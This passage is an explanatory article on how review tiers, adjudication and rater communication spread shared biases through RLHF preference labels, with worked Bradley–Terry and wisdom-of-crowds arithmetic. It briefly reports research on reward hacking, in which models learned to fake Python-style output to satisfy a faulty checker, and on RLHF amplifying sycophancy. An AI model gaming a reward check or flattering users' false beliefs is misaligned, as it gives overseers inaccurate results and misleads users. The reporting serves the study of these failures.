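# How Review Tiers, Adjudication and Rater Communication Spread One Person's Judgment Through Preference Labels

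## How do raters come to know each other's judgments?

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human opinion. They pay people, called raters, to read two or more responses a model has written to the same prompt and record which is best. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score new responses roughly as the raters would, and use its scores to train the chatbot further. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

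A label can reflect more than one person's opinion, because people learn each other's judgments through four channels before the dataset is finished. Review tiers are levels of staff who check, correct, accept or reject the labels of the level below. Adjudication is any procedure that turns conflicting labels into one. In a calibration meeting, raters compare their labels on sample items so that they apply the same standard. In an annotator forum, which is a chat channel or message board, they ask about and discuss their tasks. Through each channel, one person's mistake or taste can spread to everyone's labels.

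### From a choice to a score

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that NVIDIA obtained from more than 6,400 raters through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and each explained their rating in a sentence or two. The scale has no zero, so a rater who saw no difference still had to favor one response unless she declared both invalid.

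A reward model gives each response a numerical score. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Cheems*, a Chinese-language preference dataset and benchmark, train theirs with the standard Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that response A beats response B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded winner. If the model scores A two points above B, the penalty is 0.13 when the label favors A and 2.13 when it favors B. In the second case, training raises B's score relative to A's.

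That formula uses only which response won and which lost. A label of B therefore has the same effect on training whether the rater chose B, a supervisor changed A to B, or three people agreed on B to finish sooner. When labels are wrong in the same way, their effects add up instead of cancelling out.

### One comparison, from first label to forum

In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. Response A gives three short, sound instructions. Response B is longer and friendlier, but it recommends bleach, which damages wool.

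Ruth gets the item first and picks A. This is a first-pass label, made without seeing anyone else's judgment of the item. Other people's opinions may still influence her, because many operations score raters against an answer key. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) collected sentiment labels on comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, mixed in answer-key items at a rate of 2 percent, and paused and retrained raters whose agreement fell below a threshold. A rater in that position has reason to consider which answer is probably in the key, as well as what she thinks. Some developers have avoided this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's early RLHF work with Anthropic's in 2022, which did not select raters by agreement. Anthropic hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter filtering.

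Paul, a reviewer one tier up, comes next. In some operations he would form his own view before seeing Ruth's. Scale AI's *building autoraters for expert level reasoning data* describes a pipeline for difficult academic questions in which the reviewer also solves the problem blind, the two experts talk if needed to reach consensus, and another person makes a final check. Elsewhere the reviewer starts from an existing label. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, one expert reviews every proposed label and passes or revises it, a second takes the cases that need another look, and a third settles disagreements.

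Preference data goes through similar tiers of review. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a forerunner of the NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI gave every annotation at least two human reviews. Wen and colleagues give the most detailed account. Their 29 raters each completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. A "data delivery" team checked 30 percent of the results, a "data operations" team made a second 30 percent check, and researchers then validated the output. At that pace, the delivery team would check about 350 comparisons a day.

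Suppose Paul sees that Ruth chose A. He likes thorough answers and misses the bleach, so he changes the label to B. His judgment can now spread because his label replaces hers, because other raters learn from it, or because they feel pressure to agree with it.

Replacement is the simplest way for one person's judgment to spread. A different label replaces the original rater's in the record, but nobody changes their mind. *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment through preference optimization* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which reviewers rewrote entries that contributors had rejected. The project paired the old and new versions to make its preference data, so the reviewer's edit was itself the label.

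Ruth may treat Paul's correction as information. She reasons that he has more experience and has probably noticed something she didn't, so she leans toward longer answers from then on. This may be sensible, since reviewers sometimes do know better. She may also change her ratings under pressure, even if she still thinks A is the better answer. Repeated corrections could get her fired and arguing earns her nothing, so she gives Paul what he seems to want.

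Replacement changes one item, while information and pressure change the labels Ruth gives afterwards, on items Paul may never open. Information and pressure look alike in the data, although a rater who merely complied would probably return to her own opinion once nobody was checking.

Reviewers have a reason to agree with a label, because approving it is usually quicker than contesting it. Wen and colleagues let later reviewers reject labels that earlier ones had approved, which they say encourages "thorough independent assessment rather than simple agreement". But they also mixed test items into the reviewers' work, and the teams had agreed on the answers to those items together. A reviewer could therefore do well on them by matching the teams' shared view, even if that view was wrong.

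Now Ines labels the same pair without seeing either verdict, and picks A. Such disagreements are common. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that, in a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, the two screened experts who judged each pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. Blind raters can still gain by agreeing. Wen and colleagues required pairs of blind raters to reach 90 percent agreement, which gives each rater some reason to guess the other's choice. In the rug case, the file now shows one label for A and one for B. Unless someone kept Ruth's first-pass label, nobody can tell that two of the three people chose A.

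Adjudication must produce a single answer, and the method determines how much people learn about each other's judgments. In Wen and colleagues' procedure, the two raters hold an "alignment discussion" and try to reach consensus based on the written guidelines, not personal judgment. Serious disagreements they can't resolve go to the delivery team, then the operations team, and finally the algorithm's developers. Each rater hears the other's view after forming her own, and both gain by agreeing because agreement ends the discussion. Ruth, whom Paul has already corrected once, may well argue for B, and if Ines gives way, she is yielding to Paul's opinion through Ruth.

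Raters can vote on a label without seeing each other's judgments. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three raters compared each pair of research reports independently, and the organizers adjudicated only where no majority emerged or the disagreement pointed to real ambiguity. They also fixed pay in advance regardless of the labels, which removed one motive for conforming. Other projects appoint people to settle disagreements. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, conflicts go to a senior validator and the difficult ones go to a small panel.

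Wang and colleagues resolve disagreements by calculation. They keep the three labels that agree most with each other, discard the item if those three lie more than two points apart, and otherwise average them. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3, the rounded result is −2, and the two who preferred the other response have no effect on it, even though no rater has influenced another.

Suppose the rug question ends as a B, and a team lead presents it to a dozen raters at a calibration meeting as a useful example. Whether they hear the verdict before or after making up their own minds depends on how the lead runs the session. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, raters first labeled 15 or 30 items alone, then went over their disagreements in a "norming discussion". In *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), all raters reviewed a pilot sequence together and aligned their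 criteria for pairwise comparison, so a rater could easily hear a colleague's opinion before forming one. A senior colleague may also be involved, as in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), where a large difference between raters led the whole group to meet with one.

At this stage, raters often have to agree with reference labels to get the work. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, held group debriefings for the raters of its preference corpus and admitted to live labeling only those who matched expert labels well enough. SafeTutors required at least 80 percent agreement with its answer key.

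Finally, a rater who missed the meeting asks on the forum whether a friendly, detailed answer should win when one of its steps is bad. Someone replies that detail usually wins. Anyone can read the reply, including people who haven't yet seen a similar item, and if they follow it, they avoid being corrected later.

There is little public evidence about communication between raters. Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, report that IBM's researchers reached in-house workers through Slack groups and calls but outside workers only through an intermediary. Both groups wrote test conversations rather than comparing responses. A dispute over pay revealed internal forums at GlobalLogic, a contractor with about 1,800 employees rating, labeling and training Google's AI products. Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI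 workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*, describes a union's charge that the company barred workers from discussing wages on the forums, and quotes a task lead on a team of "super-raters" who said that managers deleted posts about working conditions.

Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) mentions internal chats in which raters worried about a new rule against skipping prompts outside their expertise. Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms", so some of this work may measure a model's quality without training a reward model. Under the rule, a rater who has to judge a chemistry answer without knowing chemistry might want a colleague's opinion, having little else to go on.

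### Why operators want raters to compare notes

The practices exist because raters make mistakes and guidelines leave gaps. A second person can catch a wrong click or a mention of bleach that the first rater overlooked, and newcomers learn the task faster from corrections than from a long manual. If the guidelines don't say whether a pleasant tone outweighs a bad instruction, it is better for someone to decide once than for every rater to improvise.

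Not all disagreement between raters is error. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work on toxic comments, distinguishes disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise from disagreement that remains because people hold different opinions. Review and discussion are sensible remedies for missing context and vague instructions, but they can also suppress honest differences of taste. The agreement score improves in either case.

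Operators tend to read a high agreement score as a sign of quality. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), five French graduate students divided citizens' contributions to a public consultation into separate arguments. After a third of the work, four of them met to discuss contributions on which two raters had differed widely. The average distance between raters' divisions then fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The paper credits the meeting with improving the annotations, but the drop shows only that the raters' divisions became more alike. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but attribute it partly to filtering out outlying labels and the most disputed items.

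Some operators worry about influence. For example, Scale AI gave its experts live hints from AI models as they worked, but withheld the correct answer to avoid biasing them.

### How little developers publish

Most of the procedures above come from academic groups or from companies releasing open datasets. The developers of the best-known chatbots disclose far less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 34 points about the resources behind their main models, including data workers' instructions, pay, location and protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM earned all 34, so secrecy is at least partly a choice. None of the index's 100 indicators covers how a company settles disagreements between raters, so a company could earn a perfect score without disclosing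 this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that although OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave, outsiders do not know how that document translates into data collection.

Research papers are only somewhat more open. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers mentioned rater training for 18.7 percent of the tasks and released guidelines for 34.1 percent, and they often left out adjudication. Kunilovskaya and colleagues point out that a team may have taken a step without reporting it, but the omission leaves readers unable to reconstruct who saw whose judgment. The labels seldom help, because preference datasets that keep each rater's own choice are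 "scarce", according to *Whose Gold?*.

Even the buyer of preference labels may not know how a vendor trained its raters. Wang and colleagues commissioned labels and noticed that scores from the raters managed by Scale AI peaked near −2 and 2, indicating firm preferences, while scores from Translated's raters, who handled the multilingual items, clustered near zero. They suspected that Scale AI "might explicitly or implicitly train annotators" to judge more strongly, but they could only guess whether this or easier prompts in the multilingual part explained the gap.

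## Why does it matter to a reward model whether raters err together?

Developers pay for several labels on the same comparison because the average of several opinions is usually closer to the truth than one opinion. This works when the raters make different mistakes. If Ruth and Ines both overrate a response because Paul has corrected them both, the average is as wrong as either of their ratings. Mistakes that raters make together are called correlated errors.

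### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose every pair of responses has a correct score on a scale like NVIDIA's, from −3 to 3. A rater's error is her label minus that score. Assume that the errors average zero, that every rater's errors have the same variance s² (the average squared error), and that any two raters' errors have the same correlation r. This correlation is 0 if the two raters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err identically.

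The error of an average of n labels is the sum of n errors, divided by n. Squaring that sum produces n squared errors, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different raters' errors, each worth r·s² on average. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

If r is 0, this is s²/n, which falls toward zero as the number of raters grows. If r is positive, only the second term shrinks, and the variance cannot fall below r·s². This is because each rater's error can be split into a part that all raters share and a part that is hers alone. The correlation r is the shared part's fraction of the variance, and averaging reduces only the rest.

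The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise. Setting s²/k equal to the variance above and solving for k gives

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent raters. Adding more raters raises this equivalent number toward a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation, so at 0.3 it never exceeds about 3.3.

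| Raters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.11 |
| Upper limit | none | 10 | 3.3 | 1.11 |

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies the same formula to hiring panels and grant committees. If twelve evaluators' biases correlate at 0.9, averaging their scores removes bias about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators' scores would, so the panel is hardly more accurate than one member. Its scores are still much steadier, because averaging cuts their random variation to 0.29 of one member's.

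*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) says that nobody has directly measured r among raters who produce preference labels. For AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

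*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that correlation between votes on the same prompt made practically no difference to the precision of votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. But Arena prompts hardly ever repeat, and the paper didn't check for other kinds of correlation. Arena's visitors also have no reviewer to satisfy, so the result is only weak evidence about paid raters who do.

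The formula assumes that every pair of raters has the same correlation. When a few people influence everyone else, the average also shifts toward those people's opinions.

### Why more data does not help

The effective number of raters describes a single comparison, but a reward model learns from thousands, so some shared mistakes average out. For example, five raters who all misread an ambiguous prompt may happen to favor a long response, then favor a short one on the next such prompt. Over a large dataset, mistakes like these aren't consistently related to length or any other feature of the responses.

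If a reviewer likes bullet points on the first item, she probably still likes them on the nine-thousandth, so each label she influences pushes the reward model in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk separate this push from the loss of precision. They suspect that stressful working conditions make raters favor emotionally validating responses. In their invented example, affected raters produce 20 percent of the labels and are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a validating response, which raises the overall win rate of validating responses by 3 points. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, raising the correlation within clusters from 0 to 0.2 cuts the effective number of raters from 1,000 to 25, but the win rate still rises by the same 3 points.

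Collecting more labels gives the reward model stronger evidence for a shift that raters share. Suppose formatted answers win 52.5 percent of comparisons when they should win half. In 100 independent comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 2.5-point excess could easily be chance. In 10,000, the standard error is half a point, and the excess is five times that.

### One reviewer's taste, as a reward

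The Bradley–Terry formula also works in reverse, from a win rate to a difference in reward. If A beats B with probability p, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = reward of A − reward of B

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. It is zero for an even split and grows as the split becomes more lopsided.

Two hypothetical answers have the same content, but one uses headings and bullet points and the other is plain text. Raters split evenly between them, so the reward model learns no difference in reward. Then Nora, a reviewer who likes formatting, checks every label. She approves the half that favor the formatted answer and reverses half of the others, so the formatted answer wins 50 + 25 = 75 percent of the time. Those are odds of 3 to 1, and the reward model learns a gap of ln 3, about 1.10.

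If Nora had instead been one of 20 raters with equal shares of the work and had always chosen the formatted answer, she would have contributed 5 percent of the labels. The other 19 raters, splitting evenly, would have added another 47.5 percent in favor of the formatted answer. It would then have won 52.5 percent of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.10. Nora's taste has eleven times as much effect on the reward when she is a reviewer, even though she lets half of the labels she dislikes stand.

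Checking fewer labels would limit Nora's influence. If she checked 30 percent of them, as each team did in Wen and colleagues' project, the formatted answer would win 57.5 percent of the time and the gap would be 0.30. These figures leave out anything the raters learn from her corrections.

A gap of 1.10 is most harmful when one answer is better than the other. Suppose a correct answer would normally beat a subtly wrong one three times in four, which is also a gap of 1.10. If the reward model adds the two effects, formatting only the wrong answer will tie the scores.

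Preferences of this size occur in real labels. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) analyzed MultiPref, the public dataset that *Whose Gold?* also examined. When only one of two responses contained Markdown formatting, the formatted response won by 2.7 to 1, a log-odds of 0.98. Some of the formatted responses may also have been better in other ways, so the figure is not a measure of bias alone.

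### How training amplifies the gap

When developers train the chatbot to earn higher rewards, they add a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the model they started with. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the ideal solution to this trade-off, in which a reward gap multiplies the odds of the favored response by exp(gap/λ).

Suppose the chatbot starts out choosing the formatted version of an answer half the time. With λ = 1, Nora's gap of 1.10 raises the odds to 3 to 1, so the chatbot chooses formatting 75 percent of the time, as often as formatted answers won in the labels. With λ = 0.1, the same gap raises the odds to 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049 to 1. Even the gap of 0.10 from Nora's work as an ordinary rater raises the odds to 2.7 to 1 at that λ, so the chatbot chooses formatting 73 percent of the time.

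The training procedure doesn't require the chatbot to match the proportions in the labels. The formatted answer won three out of four comparisons, but it gets the higher reward every time. Adding bullet points is also much easier than answering a hard question correctly.

Some systems use the reward without further training by generating several responses and returning the one with the highest score. If four responses are equally good and each has an even chance of being formatted, at least one is formatted 15 times in 16. A formatted response then wins whether the score gap between formatted and unformatted responses is 1.10 or 0.10. A small gap matters less when the responses differ in quality.

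Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of selection on chatbots' tendency to agree with users' false beliefs. They first proved that under weak optimization a trait becomes more common if responses with it earn more reward on average than responses without it. For each test prompt, they then scored 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models scored the endorsements higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, even though the initial preference was small in both cases.

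Ferrara and colleagues found that a shared bias passed from labels into a trained model. They added signatures to existing responses and simulated 60 annotators, most of whom favored names typical of women. When two responses differed only in the name, the favored one won at a log-odds of 0.95, a little less than Nora's gap. They then trained a chatbot on the labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model but relies on the same Bradley–Terry formula. The chatbot's probability of signing with a woman's name rose from 0.50 to 0.96. The ideal solution at their penalty of 0.1 would have put the odds in the thousands, but the chatbot's preference was still much stronger than the one in the labels.

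They also proved that a trained model can express only the part of a bias that its annotators share. The model responds to a prompt without any information about who labeled what. If one rater likes formatting and another dislikes it equally, the model can't represent both tastes, and they largely cancel. A reviewer who moves everyone in one direction changes the shared part, which doesn't cancel. Dissent offers limited protection, however. For names typical of Black Americans, a third of the simulated annotators leaned the other way, and the trained model still signed with such names 99 percent of the time.

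Training does not always amplify a preference that raters share. When Ferrara and colleagues trained the same small model on MultiPref's human labels, its answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words), consistent with the raters' preference for longer answers. The raters preferred Markdown just as strongly, but the share of answers containing it rose only from 58 to 62 percent, which is within the variation between training runs. One possible reason is that the responses differed in formatting in only 26 percent of the judgments, compared with 59 percent for length. The model still learned some of the preference for Markdown, since its implicit scores predicted the raters' choices better when formatting differed.

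A reward model can also exaggerate what it learned. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as length, list formatting and jargon, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4 percent of evaluations. Nora's taste could therefore affect a real chatbot by more or less than her gap of 1.10.

### Why random mistakes do less harm

Nora changed a quarter of all the labels. If raters had instead clicked the wrong button on a random quarter, as many mistakes would have favored formatted answers as plain ones, so the split between them would have stayed even and formatting would have gained no reward.

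Random mistakes weaken real preferences. Suppose a better answer would win 75 percent of the time, but 20 percent of the labels are wrong regardless of what the responses contain. The better answer then wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65 percent of the time, and its reward advantage falls from 1.10 to 0.62. It still scores higher, so training favors it, but less strongly.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured this blurring by randomly swapping labels in a public preference dataset. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of labels were swapped for a small reward model and 33 percent for a larger one. At 50 percent, where the labels carry no information, picking the highest-scoring response was no better than picking at random.

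The blurring was somewhat uneven. As the swaps increased, the correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so noise made the reward model rely more on length. Wu nearly destroyed the signal by swapping labels on the 30 percent of pairs that were hardest to call, but left it largely intact by swapping the easiest 30 percent. Reviewers probably also feel freest to follow their own taste on close calls.

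*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) directly compares random and systematic error by training language models on decimal arithmetic, with an automatic checker awarding the reward. When the checker made a moderate number of random errors, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. To introduce systematic error, the checker was set to accept any response containing a chosen word, right or wrong. Accuracy stopped improving too early when the word was "Certainly". When it was "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero, because the models learned to write something resembling Python code and then make up the output.

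These checks were automatic, and a single word guaranteed full reward. Nora's corrections seem unlikely to cause such a complete collapse, because a preference for formatting only adds to a response's score. Still, the comparison supports the main point that a model can learn to trigger an error only if the error is consistent. Egashira and colleagues also found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. An audit that only counts wrong labels could likewise miss the difference between Nora's reversals and random errors in a quarter of the labels.

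Not every consistent error is dangerous. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models learned to avoid that format and recovered. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checks, concludes that systematic errors behave much like noise if the model cannot exploit them to gain reward. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a systematic shift in how raters used a rating scale barely affected reward models' accuracy, presumably because it did not favor any particular kind of response. Errors that favor certain formatting are more worrying because almost any answer can be formatted that way.

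### When the reviewer is right

The same arithmetic applies to good judgment. In the wool rug example, half of the raters might choose the friendly answer because they don't know that bleach damages wool. If a reviewer who does know reverses half of their labels, the sound answer wins 75 percent of the time and gains a reward advantage of 1.10. As one rater among 20, she would have given it an advantage of only 0.10. With the larger advantage, training makes the chatbot much less likely to recommend bleach, as the developer wanted.

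Whether a reviewer corrects mistakes or replaces opinions depends partly on whether the question has an objective answer, a distinction Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) draw in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*. A reviewer can correct a mistake about what bleach does to wool because that is a matter of fact. But if half of all readers prefer plain text, an even split is the accurate result, and Nora's 75 percent misrepresents them even if her taste is excellent.

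An operator cannot tell from the finished labels which of these has happened. Ferrara and colleagues prove that if every annotator's bias toward a feature rises by some amount and the feature's true value falls by the same amount, the probability of every label stays the same. More labels from the same people would therefore not help. The operator needs outside evidence, such as a factual check, first-pass labels saved before the review, or, as Ferrara and colleagues suggest, a small set of judgments from people known to be free of the bias.

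## What happens to a crowd's estimates when its members see each other's?

Researchers who study social influence usually ask people to estimate quantities with a known correct value, such as the length of a border. This lets them measure the error of each person's estimate and of the average, before and after people see each other's answers. People can also move a numerical estimate part of the way toward someone else's, which they can't do when choosing between two responses.

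### Why a crowd can beat its members

Ruth, Ines and Paul guess the weight of a rug that weighs 10 kilograms. They say 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. But the average of their guesses is 11, and its squared error is only 1. The diversity prediction theorem accounts for the difference:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared error of the group's average. Diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and their average, which here is (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6.

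To prove it, call the truth T, the group's average m and any one guess x. Then x − T = (x − m) + (m − T), and squaring both sides gives

(x − T)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − T) + (m − T)²

Averaging this over everyone eliminates the middle term, because the distances x − m add up to zero. This leaves average individual error = diversity + collective error.

Diversity is never negative, so a group's average is at least as accurate as its members are on average. If diversity falls, then individual error falls, collective error rises, or both, depending on where members move their estimates. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a group that loses diversity must become less accurate.

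| | Guesses | Average individual error | Diversity | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before they see each other's guesses | 8, 11, 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| All adopt the average | 11, 11, 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All copy Ruth | 8, 8, 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All copy Paul | 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

If everyone copies Ruth, the three people's individual answers become more accurate on average, but the average of those answers becomes less accurate. An operator who scored each person separately would see improvement, even though a developer who averaged their answers would get worse data.

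### The Zurich experiment

For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues divided 144 students at ETH Zurich into groups of 12. Each student sat alone in a cubicle and gave five estimates in a row for each of six quantities: Switzerland's population density, the length of its border with Italy, the number of inhabitants Zurich gained in 2006, and the numbers of murders, rapes and assaults registered in Switzerland that year.

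On two questions, each student saw only her own previous answer before estimating again. On two others, she also saw the group's average from the previous round. On the last two, she saw everyone's estimates from every earlier round. The questions rotated among these conditions, so each condition produced results from 24 combinations of group and question.

An estimate within 10 percent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20 percent earned half of that, and one within 40 percent earned a quarter. All five rounds counted toward the payment, and the students learned the correct answer only at the end. They earned nothing for agreeing with each other, unlike a rater who has to match an answer key to keep her job.

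A few huge guesses distorted the ordinary averages. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, but the students' first estimates averaged 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back. The geometric mean of the murder estimates was 174. The group's geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate 77 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the ordinary average.

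When people saw each other's estimates, the estimates moved much closer together, but the collective error did not fall significantly. When people had no information about others' estimates, neither the spread nor the collective error changed much.

Exchanging information also left the truth closer to the edge of a group's range of estimates. Lorenz and colleagues counted how many of the 12 estimates lay above the truth and how many lay below it, and took the smaller number as a score. The score runs from 6, when the truth is right in the middle of the estimates, to 0, when everyone guessed too high or everyone guessed too low. Groups that exchanged information scored about one point lower than groups that didn't. An outsider who assumed that the truth lay near the middle of their narrow range would be wrong more often.

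Finally, the students rated their certainty from 1 to 6 after their first and last estimates, and their ratings rose substantially more when they had seen other people's answers.

Lorenz and colleagues also found that collective error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average, and they explain why. On all six questions the geometric mean was too low, while the ordinary average, inflated by the huge guesses, was too high. A student who had guessed 174 murders and then saw an average of 838 would raise her estimate, and the true number happened to be higher than her guess. If people had typically guessed too high, the same feedback would have made their estimates worse.

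The students' first estimates, made before they saw any others, were already less diverse in the two conditions that provided information about other students' estimates. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who expect others to see their guesses may avoid extreme ones. If so, even a first-pass label is not fully independent when the rater knows her colleagues will see it.

### Who benefits?

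*Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (Farrell, 2011) reanalyzed the Zurich data and found that the students' individual estimates improved when they exchanged information. The students also earned more, so their greater confidence may have had some basis.

Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, did not dispute that individual error fell. They pointed out that the theorem requires this when diversity falls and collective error stays the same. They also noted that the students had stated their confidence before they learned what they had earned. They were concerned about an outside decision-maker who consults a group of confident experts and assumes that the truth lies somewhere among their answers, when the experts have converged on a wrong one. They called this "collective tunnel vision".

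In preference labeling, the developer is the outside decision-maker. If she averages several labels for each comparison, collective error matters more than individual error. If she buys only one label per comparison, individual accuracy matters more for that item, but it does not protect the reward model from a taste the raters share.

Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, argued that whether influence helps or harms a crowd depends on how diverse and how accurate the crowd is to begin with. They simulated 100 people whose estimates drifted toward both the group's ordinary average and their own first guesses. As in Zurich, a few high guesses kept the ordinary average above the geometric mean, so influence always pushed the geometric mean upward.

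When the truth was about 2.5 times the geometric mean of the group's starting estimates, influence almost always reduced the collective error. When the truth was 10 percent higher than that mean, a little influence helped, but a lot moved the group's estimate past the truth. When the truth was 13 percent lower, any influence increased the error.

Mavrodiev and colleagues treat the Zurich experiment as a case where seeing others' estimates did harm, and write that collective error rose there, but Lorenz and colleagues reported that it fell slightly. A fall fits the model better, since the geometric means in Zurich were 12 to 55 percent too low. A weakness of the model is that it assumes everyone responds equally to the average, whether or not they know anything about the question.

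### Influence weights

In a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces her estimate with a weighted average of her own and other people's, using fixed weights. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, their estimates normally converge on the same weighted average of the first estimates. The weight of a person's first estimate in that final average is her influence weight, and the influence weights add up to 1.

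Suppose a team lead guesses that the 10-kilogram rug weighs 14 kilograms, and four raters guess 8, 9, 11 and 12. In every round, each rater moves halfway to the lead's current estimate. The lead gives half the weight to her own estimate and an eighth to each rater's. After one round the lead says 12 and the raters say 11, 11.5, 12.5 and 13. Eventually they all say 12, which is

0.5 × 14 + 0.125 × (8 + 9 + 11 + 12)

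The lead therefore has an influence weight of 0.5, and each rater has 0.125. A simple average of the five first guesses would have been 10.8.

These weights also determine the effective number of raters. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) gives a general formula for the variance of the group's final estimate. If the first estimates are independent and each has variance s², it reduces to s²Σw², where Σw² is the sum of the squared influence weights. Setting this equal to s²/k, as before, gives

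k = 1/Σw²

Five people with equal weights of 0.2 count as five, but if the lead has a weight of 0.5 and the other four have 0.125 each, they count as 1/(0.25 + 4 × 0.015625) = 3.2. Hiring more raters helps little, because k stays below 4 as long as the lead keeps half the weight.

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson proved a general version of this in 2010. In DeGroot's model, a growing crowd whose first estimates are right on average converges on the truth only if the largest influence weight shrinks toward zero, because Σw² is at least the square of that weight.

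Unequal influence also adds to the problem of correlated errors. If the errors in the first estimates have correlation r, the variance becomes s²[r + (1 − r)Σw²]. At a correlation of 0.3, the lead and her four raters are equivalent to 1.9 independent people, compared with 2.3 if all five had equal influence.

The formula for k covers only the scatter of the estimates. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (2026) points out that most theoretical work assumes people's independent estimates are right on average, but that experiments suggest they usually err in one direction, as they did in Zurich. A group with such a bias may gain from listening to one person who doesn't share it. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, conclude that concentrated influence can help when a crowd's first estimates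 are not centered on the truth. The lead in the example made matters worse because her raters' guesses already averaged exactly 10.

### Equal and central positions

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola compared equal and concentrated influence in an experiment published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online, showed them pictures and asked questions such as how many candies were in a jar or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. Participants answered three times, and their pay depended on the accuracy of the final answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes the experiment in detail.

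Some participants belonged to networks of 40 people in which everyone had the same number of connections, and others to networks of 40 in which one randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else. Between rounds, participants in both kinds of network saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, but not the shape of the network. A control group saw no one else's answers.

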